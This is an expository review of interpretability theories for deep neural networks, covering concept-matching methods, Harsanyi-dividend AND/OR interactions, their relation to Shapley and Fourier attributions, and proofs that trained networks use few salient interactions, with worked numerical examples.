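# Theories of how deep neural networks represent knowledge: interactions, directions and the structure of data

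## What a theory of a network's knowledge must explain

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, which training sets from examples. A trained network can pick out the dog in a photograph or complete a sentence about French history, so in some sense it holds knowledge. No programmer entered this knowledge item by item, and nobody can identify it directly from the numbers. Theories of how networks represent knowledge are attempts to work out what form it takes, from first principles where possible. They disagree, partly because the evidence is incomplete and partly because they address different questions.

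### A classifier that recognises dogs

An image classifier takes a photograph as a long list of pixel values and outputs a score for each category in its training data, such as "dog". It computes these scores through a series of layers. A layer forms weighted sums of the numbers from the previous layer and applies a simple nonlinear rule to each sum, commonly one that replaces negative values with zero. The multipliers in those sums are the weights. The results are the layer's activations, and each position that produces one is a unit, or neuron. The weights stay fixed after training, while the activations vary with the photograph. If a layer has 256 units, its activations for one photograph are a point in a 256-dimensional space, and a good deal of theory concerns directions in that space.

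Training starts from random weights. A loss function measures how badly the network's scores fit the labels on a set of example photographs, and the gradient of the loss records how it would change if each weight moved slightly. Gradient descent then moves all the weights a small step downhill:

θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

Here θ is all the weights, L is the loss and η is the step size. After many such steps the classifier gives dogs a high "dog" score, although the update rule has no term for ears or fur.

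Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, point out that none of a deep network's ingredients (its architecture, data, objective and update rule) is hidden. Researchers can also record every weight, activation and gradient. In their view, networks are hard to explain because they are complex. They suggest trying to write down a function of pixel values that distinguishes dogs from cats. People train networks because writing such a function by hand is so difficult, and the same difficulty is why a complete printout of the weights explains so little.

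A classifier outputs a list of numbers, but theories usually need a single number to explain. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2023) uses the log odds of the correct category, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability the network assigns to that category, here "dog". The log odds are 0 when p is 0.5 and about 2.2 when p is 0.9.

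### "Concept" has no agreed definition

Researchers often write that a classifier has learned a concept, such as that of a dog, but they do not all mean the same thing by it. *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026) calls the definition of a concept underspecified. The 34 responses to its survey named 40 distinct methods of explanation, which suggests disorder in the field more broadly.

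Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define a concept as "a distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge" that one can identify across different contexts. Dogs and the colour red qualify, and so might a regularity in images that no human language has a word for. The definition depends on the word "knowledge", which is no clearer than "concept". Ren and colleagues call the definition of a concept an open problem that spans cognitive science, neuroscience and mathematics. They leave it unsolved and ask whether a small set of patterns can account for how a network's score changes from one input to another. This narrower question is sensible, but nothing guarantees that a person would call those patterns concepts.

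The word "feature" is also ambiguous. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) distinguishes the content of a representation, such as floppy ears, from the vehicle that carries it, such as a direction in activation space. It is clearer to use "feature" only for the content, a property of the input that the network represents in its activations. Even papers that use the word for the vehicle differ on what qualifies. Barez and colleagues require that a feature both predict a concept and causally affect the network's behaviour. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), Joshi, Mueller and colleagues count any subspace (a line or plane through the origin, or its higher-dimensional equivalent) as a feature, and leave its meaning to be determined by further evidence. A direction that predicts the presence of a dog but has no influence on later layers would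 be a feature under Joshi and colleagues' definition but not under Barez and colleagues'.

### Matching units and directions to concepts named in advance

Earlier work avoided the problem by having people supply the concepts. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) assembled images with labels for objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours, most of them pixel by pixel, and tested every unit in a layer against 1,197 concepts. A unit in an image network responds separately at each position, so its activations form a coarse map of the image. The method enlarges this map to the size of the image and keeps only the regions where the activation is in the unit's top 0.5 per cent. It then compares these regions with those labelled as a given concept, such as "dog". The score is the total area they share across all the images divided by the total area they cover together,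 and a score above 0.04 counts as a match.

That threshold is lenient, but Bau and colleagues found that networks kept the same ranking under other thresholds. They also asked human raters to check the labels on units that people had already found interpretable. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, raters accepted 71 per cent of the method's labels and 91 per cent of labels that people had written. In the first layer, they accepted only 37 per cent of the method's labels.

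In their most instructive experiment, Bau and colleagues tested whether single units are special. They randomly rotated the 256-dimensional activation space of that last layer, so that each new axis mixed the old units. The next layer can undo such a rotation exactly, so the network's outputs need not change. After the rotation, the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80 per cent. They concluded that the match between units and concepts is a real property of the learned axes, which arbitrary axes would not show. The result is also awkward for a theory, because two versions of the same function, equally good at the task, differ about fivefold in the number of concepts they appear to contain. Performance on the task therefore cannot determine that number.

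Bau and colleagues also acknowledge that their method cannot match units to concepts missing from the label set. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) notes that only about a quarter of the concepts in the set matched any unit, and that the method does not show whether removing a unit would affect how the network handles the matching concept.

Kim and colleagues used directions instead of single units. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), an analyst picks a concept, such as striped textures, and gathers photographs that show it and random photographs for contrast. A linear classifier learns to separate the activations that the two sets produce in a chosen layer. The concept activation vector is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's decision boundary. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (2023) gives the example of testing how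 strongly a picture of a zebra correlates with stripes. The analyst can also measure how quickly the network's output changes along the vector.

This slope addresses an old objection, that activations can contain information the network never uses. For the same reason, *Explaining Explainability* (2024) separates the question of whether a concept is represented from whether it is used for the prediction. But the slope is an unreliable measure of use. According to *ICON decomposition* (2026), such scores can shift substantially after small changes to the example photographs, and adjacent layers of one network often give inconsistent scores. A concept's score also includes contributions from correlated concepts, so if most of the dogs in the example photographs are standing on grass, part of the "dog" score comes from the grass.

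Joshi and colleagues illustrate the general limit with a language model that refuses harmful requests. If a classifier can predict refusal from a layer's activations, refusal is decodable from that layer, but that doesn't establish that the model represents refusal there or that the layer computes it. Matching methods remain useful for detection, where a reliable correlation may be enough. But they find only concepts that researchers thought to test for, and they don't explain why a network trained on this data had to represent those concepts and not others.

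### Three families of theory

One family of theories, developed mostly by Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, explains a network's output using only its inputs and outputs. The analyst divides the dog photograph into, say, ten patches, called input variables, and masks some of them by replacing them with a fixed baseline value meant to carry no information. Ten patches give 2^10 = 1,024 masked states, and the network produces a score for each. The analyst then rewrites these scores as sums of interactions. An interaction is a set of patches that adds a fixed amount, its effect, to the score when all of them are visible (an AND relation) or when at least one is (an OR relation). An eye, an ear and a muzzle might form an AND interaction, so that covering any one of them removes the effect. Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026) hold in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries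 of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* that such interactions are encoded by the network as a whole, not by particular neurons.

Theories in the features-as-directions family try to explain a network's activations and use its outputs mainly as a check. Their central idea is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space. For example, the further the activations lie along the "floppy ears" direction, the more strongly that feature is present, and adding more of that direction should change the output accordingly. Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, which covers all concepts, from a weak version, which covers only some. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*, start from evidence for superposition, in which a network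 linearly represents more concepts than it has neurons. They combine theorems about when features can be recovered with techniques for separating them.

A third approach begins with the training data and the objective. If dogs and leads tend to appear together in photographs, that regularity should leave a trace in any network that fits the photographs well, and a good enough theory should be able to calculate the trace. Theorists often work with simplified networks whose training they can solve exactly, such as deep linear networks, which have layers but no nonlinear function between them. Simon and colleagues suggest that researchers who study trained networks may ultimately be studying the structure of data. This approach too seeks to explain a network's internals, but it also requires the theory to derive them from the data and objective that produced them.

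These accounts could all be correct at once. An account of a network's outputs conflicts with an account of its internals only if someone claims that one is enough to establish the other. That claim needs an argument, because two networks with identical outputs can carry out very different computations.

### Tests for a theory

Li and Zhang (2023), in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, raised the most serious worry about their own group's programme, which is that an interaction might be a mathematical transformation of the output that is guaranteed to add up correctly but corresponds to nothing the network learned. The worry also applies to directions, and this is why no single test is enough.

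Fidelity is how closely the simplified description reproduces the network's behaviour. For interactions, one compares the predicted scores with the real ones across the 1,024 masked states. For directions, one can replace a layer's activations with the theory's reconstruction and measure how much of the network's performance remains. High fidelity alone is easy to achieve, because a list with one adjustable effect per masked state can match every score exactly, even for an untrained network.

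Li and Zhang therefore require that a small number of salient interactions account for the network's score on any one input. This requirement is harder to satisfy by construction, although the number of interactions depends on how the analyst divides the input and on the threshold below which an effect counts as negligible.

A real pattern should also transfer. If the classifier learned the interaction between eye, ear and muzzle from dogs, the same interaction should appear in other dog photographs. Li and Zhang add that it should push the score in the same direction each time, and they expect separately trained networks to share many of their interactions. Barez and colleagues apply a related check to the method itself, which should give similar results when rerun with a different random seed.

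Simon and colleagues stress prediction in advance more than any other test of a theory, and theories often fall short of it. As large networks grow in size, data and computing budget, their error falls along a smooth power law. Theorists have offered many explanations for these laws, but no framework can robustly predict their exponents before they are measured.

The last test is whether the theory predicts the effects of interventions. Masking parts of the input can test a theory of outputs, but a theory of internals must predict what happens when the activations change. For example, removing the "floppy ears" direction should lower the dog score and leave unrelated scores unchanged. A null result is hard to interpret because the network may carry the same information elsewhere. According to Joshi and colleagues, even a positive result shows only that the intervention changes behaviour under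 the conditions tested; another mechanism may contribute, and the network may behave differently on new inputs.

Barez and colleagues would add human understanding to the list. It matters a great deal for practical use but bears less on whether a theory is true, since a correct account of a network could be hard to follow.

### Theorems, controlled experiments and measurements

Different kinds of evidence for these theories support different conclusions. A theorem holds for every network that meets its assumptions. Ren and colleagues prove that a network encodes relatively few interactions if very large interactions have no effect, average confidence rises as more of the input becomes visible, and confidence does not drop sharply under masking. The proof does not depend on the architecture, but researchers must measure whether a given dog classifier meets these conditions.

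In a controlled experiment, the researcher designs the structure of the task, usually for a small network, and so knows what there is to learn. If the data contain exactly five independent features, the researcher can check whether the network represents all five, then change the number and train again. Such experiments are good at isolating causes, and a single clear counterexample can disprove a universal claim. They are weaker evidence about large networks trained on photographs or text, where the structure of the data is unknown and the training is far messier.

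Measurements on trained models cover the systems people actually use, but there are no known correct answers to check them against. A procedure might find structure everywhere, even where there is none. Joshi and colleagues cite work in which automatically written descriptions of features scored well even on random structure. Barez and colleagues cite a result that a sufficiently complex mapping can align a randomly initialised network with any causal model the analyst chooses. To guard against this, researchers can train the same classifier on random labels and subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real ones, or repeat the whole analysis on an untrained network. If the "dog" direction shows up just as clearly in the untrained network, training did not produce it.

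## How a network's output is broken into interactions

The interaction account starts from a network's outputs on masked versions of a single input. The patches of the dog photograph are numbered from 1 to n, and N is the set of all of them. For any set S of patches, v(S) is the output, here the log odds of "dog", when only the patches in S are visible. v(N) is the output on the intact photograph, and v(∅) is the output with every patch masked. The photograph and the network's weights stay fixed.

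### The Harsanyi dividend

The formula that turns those numbers into interactions comes from cooperative game theory, where every coalition of players has a worth, the amount its members can secure together. In a 1963 paper on bargaining, John Harsanyi divided that worth into dividends. A coalition's dividend is its worth minus the dividends of all the smaller coalitions inside it. Quanshi Zhang's group treats the patches as players and the network's output as the worth.

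The two-variable case, which *Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023) sets out, shows the idea. Suppose the output is α with both patches masked, β with only patch 1 visible, γ with only patch 2 visible and δ with both visible. The effect of patch 1 is β − α and the effect of patch 2 is γ − α. The effect of the pair is δ − β − γ + α, which is what remains of the total change δ − α after subtracting the two single effects. For a set of any size, the effect is

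I(S) = Σ_{T ⊆ S} (−1)^{|S|−|T|} v(T)

The sum runs over every subset T of S, including S itself and the empty set, and |S| is the number of patches in S. The term for T is added if T leaves out an even number of the patches in S and subtracted if it leaves out an odd number.

Suppose the photograph has just three patches, a muzzle (1), an eye (2) and an ear (3), and the fully masked output is 0.

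| Visible patches S | Output v(S) | Effect I(S) |
|---|---|---|
| muzzle | 1 | 1 |
| eye | 0 | 0 |
| ear | 0 | 0 |
| muzzle, eye | 3 | 2 |
| muzzle, ear | 1 | 0 |
| eye, ear | 0 | 0 |
| muzzle, eye, ear | 3.5 | 0.5 |

The effect of the muzzle and eye together is 3 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 2. For all three patches it is 3.5 − 3 − 1 − 0 + 1 + 0 + 0 − 0 = 0.5. Four of the seven effects are zero, so a short rule reproduces the whole table: add 1 if the muzzle is visible, 2 more if the eye is visible too, and another 0.5 if all three patches are visible.

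Mathematicians call this formula the Möbius transform. *Learning to Understand* (Kang, Erginbas and colleagues, 2024) applied it to BERT, an early language model, further trained to judge whether film reviews are positive. For the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", the output was +0.98. "Never" and "fails" each had a strong negative effect, while the pair had a strong positive one. Masking "never" removed every interaction that contained it, and the output fell to −0.96.

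### Universal matching

The short rule reproduced the table exactly, and this was no accident of the numbers. For any masked state, the effects of all the sets inside S add up to v(S) minus the fully masked output. Zhang's group calls this property universal matching. The proof is a standard piece of inclusion and exclusion. Add up the effects of every set T inside S, writing out each one by its definition:

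Σ_{T ⊆ S} I(T) = Σ_{T ⊆ S} Σ_{L ⊆ T} (−1)^{|T|−|L|} v(L)

Now collect everything that multiplies one particular output v(L). This output appears once for each T that contains L and lies inside S. Such a T consists of L plus some choice of j patches from the k = |S| − |L| that remain, and there are C(k, j) ways to choose them. The total multiplier of v(L) is therefore

Σ_{j=0}^{k} C(k, j) (−1)^j = (1 − 1)^k

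This is 0 whenever k is at least 1. It is 1 when k = 0, which happens only if L is S itself. Every output cancels except v(S). The empty set contributes v(∅) to the sum on the left, and moving it across gives

Σ_{∅ ≠ T ⊆ S} I(T) = v(S) − v(∅)

No other assignment of AND effects has this property. The outputs with one visible patch determine the single-patch effects. With two patches visible, the only remaining unknown is that pair's effect, and the same reasoning applies to larger sets, up to the full set. In *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs*, Li and Zhang (2023) give this uniqueness as their reason for using the dividend.

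### Shapley values and other attribution methods

Many explanation methods give each input variable a single score for its contribution to the output. One of the best known, the Shapley value, also comes from game theory. The Shapley value of patch i is the average change in output when that patch is unmasked, taken over every order in which the patches can be unmasked one at a time. For the muzzle, the six possible orders give changes of 1, 1, 3, 3.5, 1 and 3.5, which average 2.17.

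The dividends give the same answer with less work. An AND effect enters the output when the last of its members appears, and in a random order each member is equally likely to be last. Each member therefore gets an equal share of the effect:

φ(i) = Σ_{S containing i} I(S) / |S|

The muzzle receives 1 + 2/2 + 0.5/3 = 2.17, the eye receives 2/2 + 0.5/3 = 1.17, and the ear receives 0.5/3 = 0.17. Before rounding, these add up to the full 3.5. The ear's score no longer shows that the ear matters only alongside the other two patches. Kang and colleagues give a similar formula for the Banzhaf value, which divides each effect by 2^(|S|−1). The Banzhaf scores are 2.125, 1.125 and 0.125, which add up to only 3.375.

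Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, extended this link to gradient-based methods. A Taylor expansion rewrites a smooth function as a sum of terms, each a constant times powers of the variables' differences from their baseline values. A term such as c(x_eye − b_eye)²(x_nose − b_nose) is zero whenever the eye or the nose is at its baseline b, so it behaves like an AND. Deng and colleagues proved that I(S) is the sum of the Taylor terms that involve exactly the variables in S. Strictly speaking, the expansion does not exist for networks that replace negative values with zero, because that rule has a kink, so for those networks they use a smooth approximation of the rule.

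Deng and colleagues then showed that fourteen attribution methods divide these terms among the variables in different ways. Occlusion-1 masks one variable and records the drop in output. In the three-patch example it gives the muzzle 3.5, the eye 2.5 and the ear 0.5. These add up to 6.5 because every member of an interaction receives its whole effect. Some other methods use only first-order terms and leave out interactions. The researchers propose that a variable should keep all of its individual effect, and that an interaction's effect should be divided in full among its members, with nothing counted twice. The Shapley value meets these conditions, as does Integrated Gradients, which averages the output's slope along a straight path from the baseline to the input.

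However, not all of the fourteen methods can be computed from the interactions alone. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 1 for each variable, the functions x₁x₂ and x₁²x₂ have the same outputs on all four masked states, so their interactions are identical. Integrated Gradients divides each Taylor term among the variables in proportion to their powers, so it splits the effect equally for x₁x₂ but gives x₁ two thirds of it for x₁²x₂. It therefore depends on how the function behaves between the masked and unmasked values, which the interactions do not reflect.

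### OR interactions

Some simple patterns look complicated when written as ANDs. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions*, give the example of a dog photograph in which either of two spotty regions is enough to trigger the same "speckles" effect. Let x_i be 1 if patch i is visible and 0 if it is masked. An OR of three patches is then

x₁ OR x₂ OR x₃ = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃

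which takes seven AND terms. An OR of m patches takes 2^m − 1, so a network that recognises sky from any one of ten blue patches would appear to have 1,023 interactions.

Li and Zhang therefore added OR interactions, whose effect disappears only when every member is masked:

I_or(S) = −Σ_{T ⊆ S} (−1)^{|S|−|T|} v(N∖T)

Here S is not empty, and N∖T means every patch except those in T. Apart from the minus sign, this is the AND formula with the visible and masked states swapped. OR effects alone can also match every output exactly, but then simple ANDs need many terms. For example, an AND of three patches takes seven OR terms.

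To use both, the method splits each output into two parts, v(S) = v_and(S) + v_or(S), where

v_and(S) = ½v(S) + γ_S and v_or(S) = ½v(S) − γ_S

There is one adjustable number γ_S for each masked state. The AND formula applies to the first part and the OR formula to the second. The two parts add up to v(S) whatever the γ values are, so the match stays exact and an optimiser is free to choose them. It looks for the values that minimise

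Σ_S |I_and(S)| + |I_or(S)|

Minimising the sum of the effects' absolute values tends to push many of them to zero, and it is much easier than minimising the number of nonzero effects. *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* (2026) uses the same procedure.

*Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) gives the example function x₁x₂x₃ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₄ + (x₄ OR x₅). Three ANDs and one OR describe it, and their absolute effects total 4. Using only ANDs requires six terms, whose absolute effects total 6, because x₄ OR x₅ becomes x₄ + x₅ − x₄x₅. Minimising this total therefore favours the shorter description.

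It does not always settle the matter. Two patches that each add 1 independently produce exactly the same outputs as an OR worth 1 plus an AND worth 1:

x₁ + x₂ = (x₁ OR x₂) + x₁x₂

Both descriptions have two terms and a total of 2, so they are equally good under the objective, even though one describes independent contributions and the other two interactions.

Chen and colleagues found that this kind of ambiguity matters in practice. They ran the extraction twice on the same sentence and the same BERT model, changing only the starting values of γ, and kept the 100 largest interactions of each type. The two runs shared only 21 per cent of their interactions. Chen and colleagues attribute this to different local minima with similar losses. But every effect is a linear function of the γ values, so the objective is convex and all its local minima have the same loss. Either the runs reached different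 solutions with the same minimum loss, or they stopped before reaching the minimum. In the first case, a better optimiser would not remove the disagreement.

Chen and colleagues extract interactions from several networks at once. For each set of variables, the main penalty applies only to the largest effect found in any of the networks, and a weaker penalty applies to all the effects. Once one network has an interaction, the others can have it with little added penalty. This gives a more stable list of interactions, and Chen and colleagues argue that shared interactions are more likely to be real. But the method makes overlap between networks more likely, so overlap is weaker evidence here than when interactions are extracted from each network separately.

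### Allowing a small error

A practical drawback of exact matching is that it also matches noise. Chen and colleagues show that if each masked output contains independent random noise with variance σ², the noise in an effect of order k has variance 2^k σ², because the effect combines 2^k outputs. At order 10, the noise is typically 32 times as large as in a single output, so the largest sets can appear to interact when they do not.

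The method therefore allows a small error in each output the description predicts. Li and Zhang suggest a limit of 5 per cent of |v(N) − v(∅)|. Zhang and colleagues (2026) use 2 per cent of the average of that difference over inputs. The allowance shortens the list, but it can also change what is on it. In the three-patch example, the limit is 5 per cent of 3.5, or 0.175. The description may then predict 3.175 instead of 3 for the muzzle and eye, and 3.325 instead of 3.5 for the whole photograph. An independent effect of 0.15 for the ear can then replace the three-patch interaction of 0.5, with every prediction still within the limit. Keeping a three-patch interaction of 0.15 instead gives the same total of absolute effects, so minimising that total does not favour either one.

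### Exact matching holds for any function

The universal matching theorem shows that AND effects can describe any set of masked outputs exactly, much as sine waves can describe any sound. Its proof never uses the fact that v comes from a neural network, so the dividends would reproduce a table of random numbers just as exactly. *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2021) therefore overstates the result when it takes exact matching to guarantee that the interactions encode the same logic as the network.

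Sparsity could be evidence about networks, because most functions are not sparse. In a table of continuous random numbers, the dividends are almost surely all nonzero, and their typical size grows with their order. A trained network that needed only a few dozen effects would be very different from such a table. The proofs of sparsity address whether there is a general reason to expect so few.

Even so, some sparsity can be obtained for any function, because there are about twice as many AND and OR effects as there are outputs to match. Putting the whole output into the AND part sets every OR effect to zero, which removes half of the candidate effects. The choice of masking value also affects sparsity, and Ren and colleagues adjust it to make the effects sparser while keeping the match exact. The same adjustments should therefore be allowed for an untrained network used as a control.

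Sparsity also determines whether the effects can be calculated for longer inputs. The direct method needs 2^n runs of the network, which is about a million for 20 variables and impractical for a page of text. In *Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transforms for Learning Polynomials*, Erginbas, Kang and colleagues (2026) avoid running all 2^n cases when only s effects are nonzero and none has an order above d. Each run returns the constant plus the sum of all the effects inside the visible set, so their algorithm can compare runs to find the total for a group of candidate effects. It discards the group if the total is zero and divides it further if not. This requires that nonzero effects never cancel exactly.

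The number of runs grows as s·d·log(n/d), where s is the number of effects, d is their maximum order and n is the number of variables. For 100 effects of order 5 or less among 1,000 variables, that is a few thousand runs, up to a constant factor. The simulations used networks of connections from digital circuits and metabolism rather than neural networks, in which small effects are rarely exactly zero.

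### AND terms and parity terms

A function that is sparse in one vocabulary can be dense in another. The main alternative for masked inputs is the Fourier transform, which uses parity functions in place of ANDs. As *A note on the Sobol' indices and interactive criteria* (2016) defines it, the parity function of a set is +1 if an even number of its members are visible and −1 if an odd number are. This is the logical operation XOR written with +1 and −1. The Fourier transform writes the output as a weighted sum of these functions:

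v(S) = Σ_{T ⊆ N} F(T) (−1)^{|S∩T|}

This too matches every function exactly. The number of terms a simple rule needs depends heavily on the vocabulary. Leaving out constants, the counts for a rule over m variables are:

| Rule | AND terms | OR terms | Parity terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND of m variables | 1 | 2^m − 1 | 2^m − 1 |
| OR of m variables | 2^m − 1 | 1 | 2^m − 1 |
| Parity of m variables | 2^m − 1 | 2^m − 1 | 1 |

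As Erginbas and colleagues point out, an AND of m variables has 2^m nonzero Fourier coefficients, counting the constant. For ten variables that is 1,024 coefficients, each of size 1/1,024. Substituting parity into the dividend formula gives I(S) = (−1)^{|S|} 2^{|S|}, so the AND effect of all ten variables together is 1,024, although the output is always +1 or −1. Large effects of opposite sign cancel in every masked state.

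In *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, Ren and colleagues acknowledge that parity and large ORs do not have sparse AND interactions. They set parity aside as untypical of classification because, they say, it involves no inference patterns. Parity would be an unusual way to classify images, but checking whether the number of visible patches is odd is a definite pattern, even though it is not an AND.

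The same difficulty affects a stronger claim in *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions*. Ren and colleagues argue that if an AND effect is not zero, the network as a whole "must equivalently encode an AND relationship", even if no neuron represents it. "Equivalently" can only mean that the outputs are the same, because the same reasoning implies that a network that computes the parity of ten variables encodes 1,023 AND relationships. Applied to the Fourier transform, it also implies that a network that computes a single ten-variable AND encodes 1,023 parities.

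Dropping small terms also has different effects in the parity and AND vocabularies. Parity functions are orthogonal, so the mean squared error over all masked states is the sum of the squares of the dropped coefficients. AND terms overlap, and all of them are active on the intact photograph. If an analyst drops 900 AND effects of 0.01 that all have the same sign, the prediction for that photograph is wrong by 9. An analyst who keeps only the large AND effects therefore needs to check the resulting predictions against the network's outputs.

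Trained networks appear to be fairly sparse in both vocabularies. Kang and colleagues examined two versions of BERT and a medical classifier built from decision trees, each with about 20 input variables. A few thousand AND effects out of roughly a million fit the masked outputs almost perfectly. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) used Fourier terms on much longer inputs, including film reviews of 256 to 512 words. It fitted decision trees to a sample of the masked outputs and read the coefficients off the trees. About 200 coefficients preserved the accuracy of the full set on both film reviews and captioned images. The two studies used different models and inputs, so their counts do not show which vocabulary needs fewer terms.

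Butler and colleagues also found that the large Fourier terms were nested. When a set of variables had one of the largest coefficients, so did more than 80 per cent of the sets formed by removing one variable from it. A single AND would produce this pattern, because its Fourier expansion gives every subset of its variables a coefficient of equal size. The nesting is therefore compatible with a network that relies on a few ANDs, but other functions could produce it too.

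Double sparsity is less puzzling when each interaction involves few variables. An AND of two variables needs only three parity terms besides the constant, and a parity of two variables needs only three AND terms. Translation takes many terms only at high orders. The highest order present is the same in all three vocabularies, because each translation uses only subsets of the original set. A finding that a network has no interactions above order 4 would therefore hold in any of them, whereas a finding that it has 50 interactions would not. Low order is thus a more robust result than a small number of interactions, but it gives no reason to prefer ANDs to parities.

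Zhang and colleagues concede much of this in their 2026 paper. They write that AND-OR interactions are "not the only possible representation" of a network's inference patterns. They describe their method as projecting those patterns onto the space of interactions, and accept that the result is not fully equivalent to the function the network computes. One reason is the choice of AND-OR interactions as the vocabulary. Another is that the method uses only two values of each variable, masked and original. For example, the functions x₁x₂ and x₁²x₂ have the same interactions when the masked value is 0 and the original value is 1, but their outputs are 0.5 and 0.25 when x₁ is 0.5 and x₂ is 1.

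## Proofs that a few interactions are enough

Any function can be written exactly as a sum of interactions, but only some functions need just a few. Quanshi Zhang's group has published two proofs that networks with certain properties need only a few salient interactions. The first, which Ren and colleagues presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2024, covers AND interactions. The second, by Zhang and colleagues in August 2026, covers AND and OR interactions together and makes fewer assumptions.

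Both proofs replace the 2^n masked outputs with n + 1 averages, one for each possible number of visible variables. From this step on, the argument no longer depends on the network's architecture. Averaging also removes most of the information about individual interactions, and both proofs have to reintroduce some of it as a measured quantity.

### Three assumptions about masked outputs

Let u(S) = v(S) − v(∅) be the change in output when the variables in S become visible, and let ū(m) be the average of u(S) over all sets of m variables. With ten variables, ū(5) is an average over 252 masked states. Ren and colleagues assume:

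- An order limit: I(S) = 0 for every set S with more than M variables.
- Monotonicity: ū(m) never falls as m rises.
- A floor under the averages: for some constant p > 0, ū(m′) ≥ (m′/m)^p ū(m) whenever m′ ≤ m.

They defend the order limit by pointing out that an AND of 100 variables would vanish as soon as any one was masked, and they regard such a pattern as overfitted. Monotonicity only requires the averages to rise, so a misleading patch can still lower the output in many masked states. The floor limits how quickly confidence falls under masking. With half the variables unmasked, the average output must be at least 50 per cent of the full output if p is 1, 35 per cent if p is 1.5, and about 0.1 per cent if p is 10.

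In the earlier three-patch example, the averages for one, two and three visible patches are 0.33, 1.33 and 3.5. They rise, but the smallest p that works is about 2.4, because so much of the output depends on patches appearing together.

### From averages to a total for each order

Let A(k) be the sum of the effects of all interactions of order k. If m of the n variables are visible, a particular set of k variables is fully visible in a fraction C(m, k)/C(n, k) of the masked states. The averages are therefore

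ū(m) = Σ_{k=1}^{M} [C(m, k)/C(n, k)] A(k)

In the three-patch example, A(1) = 1, A(2) = 2 and A(3) = 0.5. With two patches visible, each single patch appears in two thirds of the states and each pair in one third, so ū(2) = 2/3 + 2/3 = 1.33.

The relation also works in reverse:

A(k) = C(n, k) Σ_{j=0}^{k} (−1)^{k−j} C(k, j) ū(j)

The sum on the right is the k-th difference of the curve of averages. The first difference is the curve's initial slope, the second measures how that slope changes, and so on. If the averages rise in a straight line, A(k) is zero for every order above 1.

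Monotonicity and the floor confine this curve to a band. Setting m′ = 1 in the floor gives

0 ≤ ū(m) ≤ m^p ū(1)

From this Ren and colleagues derive an expression for the order totals:

A(k) = (λ^(k) n^{p+δ} + lower powers of n) ū(1), with |λ^(k)| ≤ 1

The upper limit on δ depends on a weighted sum of the λ^(k) and grows without bound as that sum approaches zero, so the totals need not grow roughly as n^p. A curve can stay inside the band and still bend sharply, and high-order differences magnify sharp bends.

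The order limit can prevent this. It makes ū(m) a polynomial in m of degree at most M. If M stays fixed while n grows, a polynomial confined to the band cannot bend sharply, and every order total stays within a constant multiple of n^p ū(1). The constant grows steeply with M, so the result is informative when M is small and there are many variables.

### Why the bound divides by what survives cancellation

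A small total for an order does not imply few interactions. A hundred effects of +1 and 99 effects of −1 add up to 1. Ren and colleagues therefore define the fraction of the effect that survives cancellation:

η^(k) = Σ_{|S|=k} I(S) / Σ_{|S|=k} |I(S)|

In this example η is 1/199. Dividing the total by η recovers the sum of the absolute effects, here 199. If an interaction counts as salient when its absolute effect is at least τ, each salient interaction uses up at least τ of that sum. The number of salient interactions of order k, R^(k), therefore satisfies

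R^(k) ≤ |A(k)| / (τ |η^(k)|)

The averages contain no information about η. Suppose that each of ten variables adds 1 to the output, and that half of the 252 five-variable sets have an effect of +1 and the other half −1. The five-variable effects cancel in every average, so the curve is exactly straight. The function satisfies all three assumptions with M = 5 and p = 1, yet it has 262 equally large interactions. The group's project page accordingly states that interactions are sparse provided that positive and negative effects do not fully cancel. The conclusion depends on this condition as much as on the three numbered assumptions, and nothing in the proof implies it.

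### Checks on three language models

Ren and colleagues tested the assumptions on three language models and 1,000 passages from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. Each model predicted the next word, and the output was the log odds of that word. The researchers used ten meaningful words in each passage as input variables and kept the other words visible. They counted an interaction as salient if its effect was at least 5 per cent of the largest effect.

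| Model | Samples with rising averages | Average number of salient interactions | Average bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 89.9% | 28.7 | 197.8 |
| LLaMA-7B | 84.5% | 50.5 | 293.2 |
| Aquila-7B | 87.5% | 30.1 | 184.2 |

Ten words have 1,024 possible subsets, counting the empty one, so both the counts and the bounds are well below the maximum. The measured p was around 0.9 to 1.5. A small network trained on tabular data about television news gave similar results, with 54 salient interactions and a bound of 229.

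The percentages describe fairly confident predictions. Ren and colleagues discarded passages where the model predicted a word such as "the", and passages where unmasking all ten words raised the log odds by less than a set amount (1, 2 or 3, depending on the model). This filter is reasonable for studying meaningful predictions, but it also makes every curve of averages end well above its starting point, which makes monotonicity more likely.

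The samples that failed the monotonicity test had on average 43, 80 and 66 salient interactions in the three models. This is 1.5 to 2.2 times as many as the monotonic samples had, but still few out of 1,024. The theorem does not apply to the samples that failed, so something else must explain their sparsity, and it may also affect the other samples.

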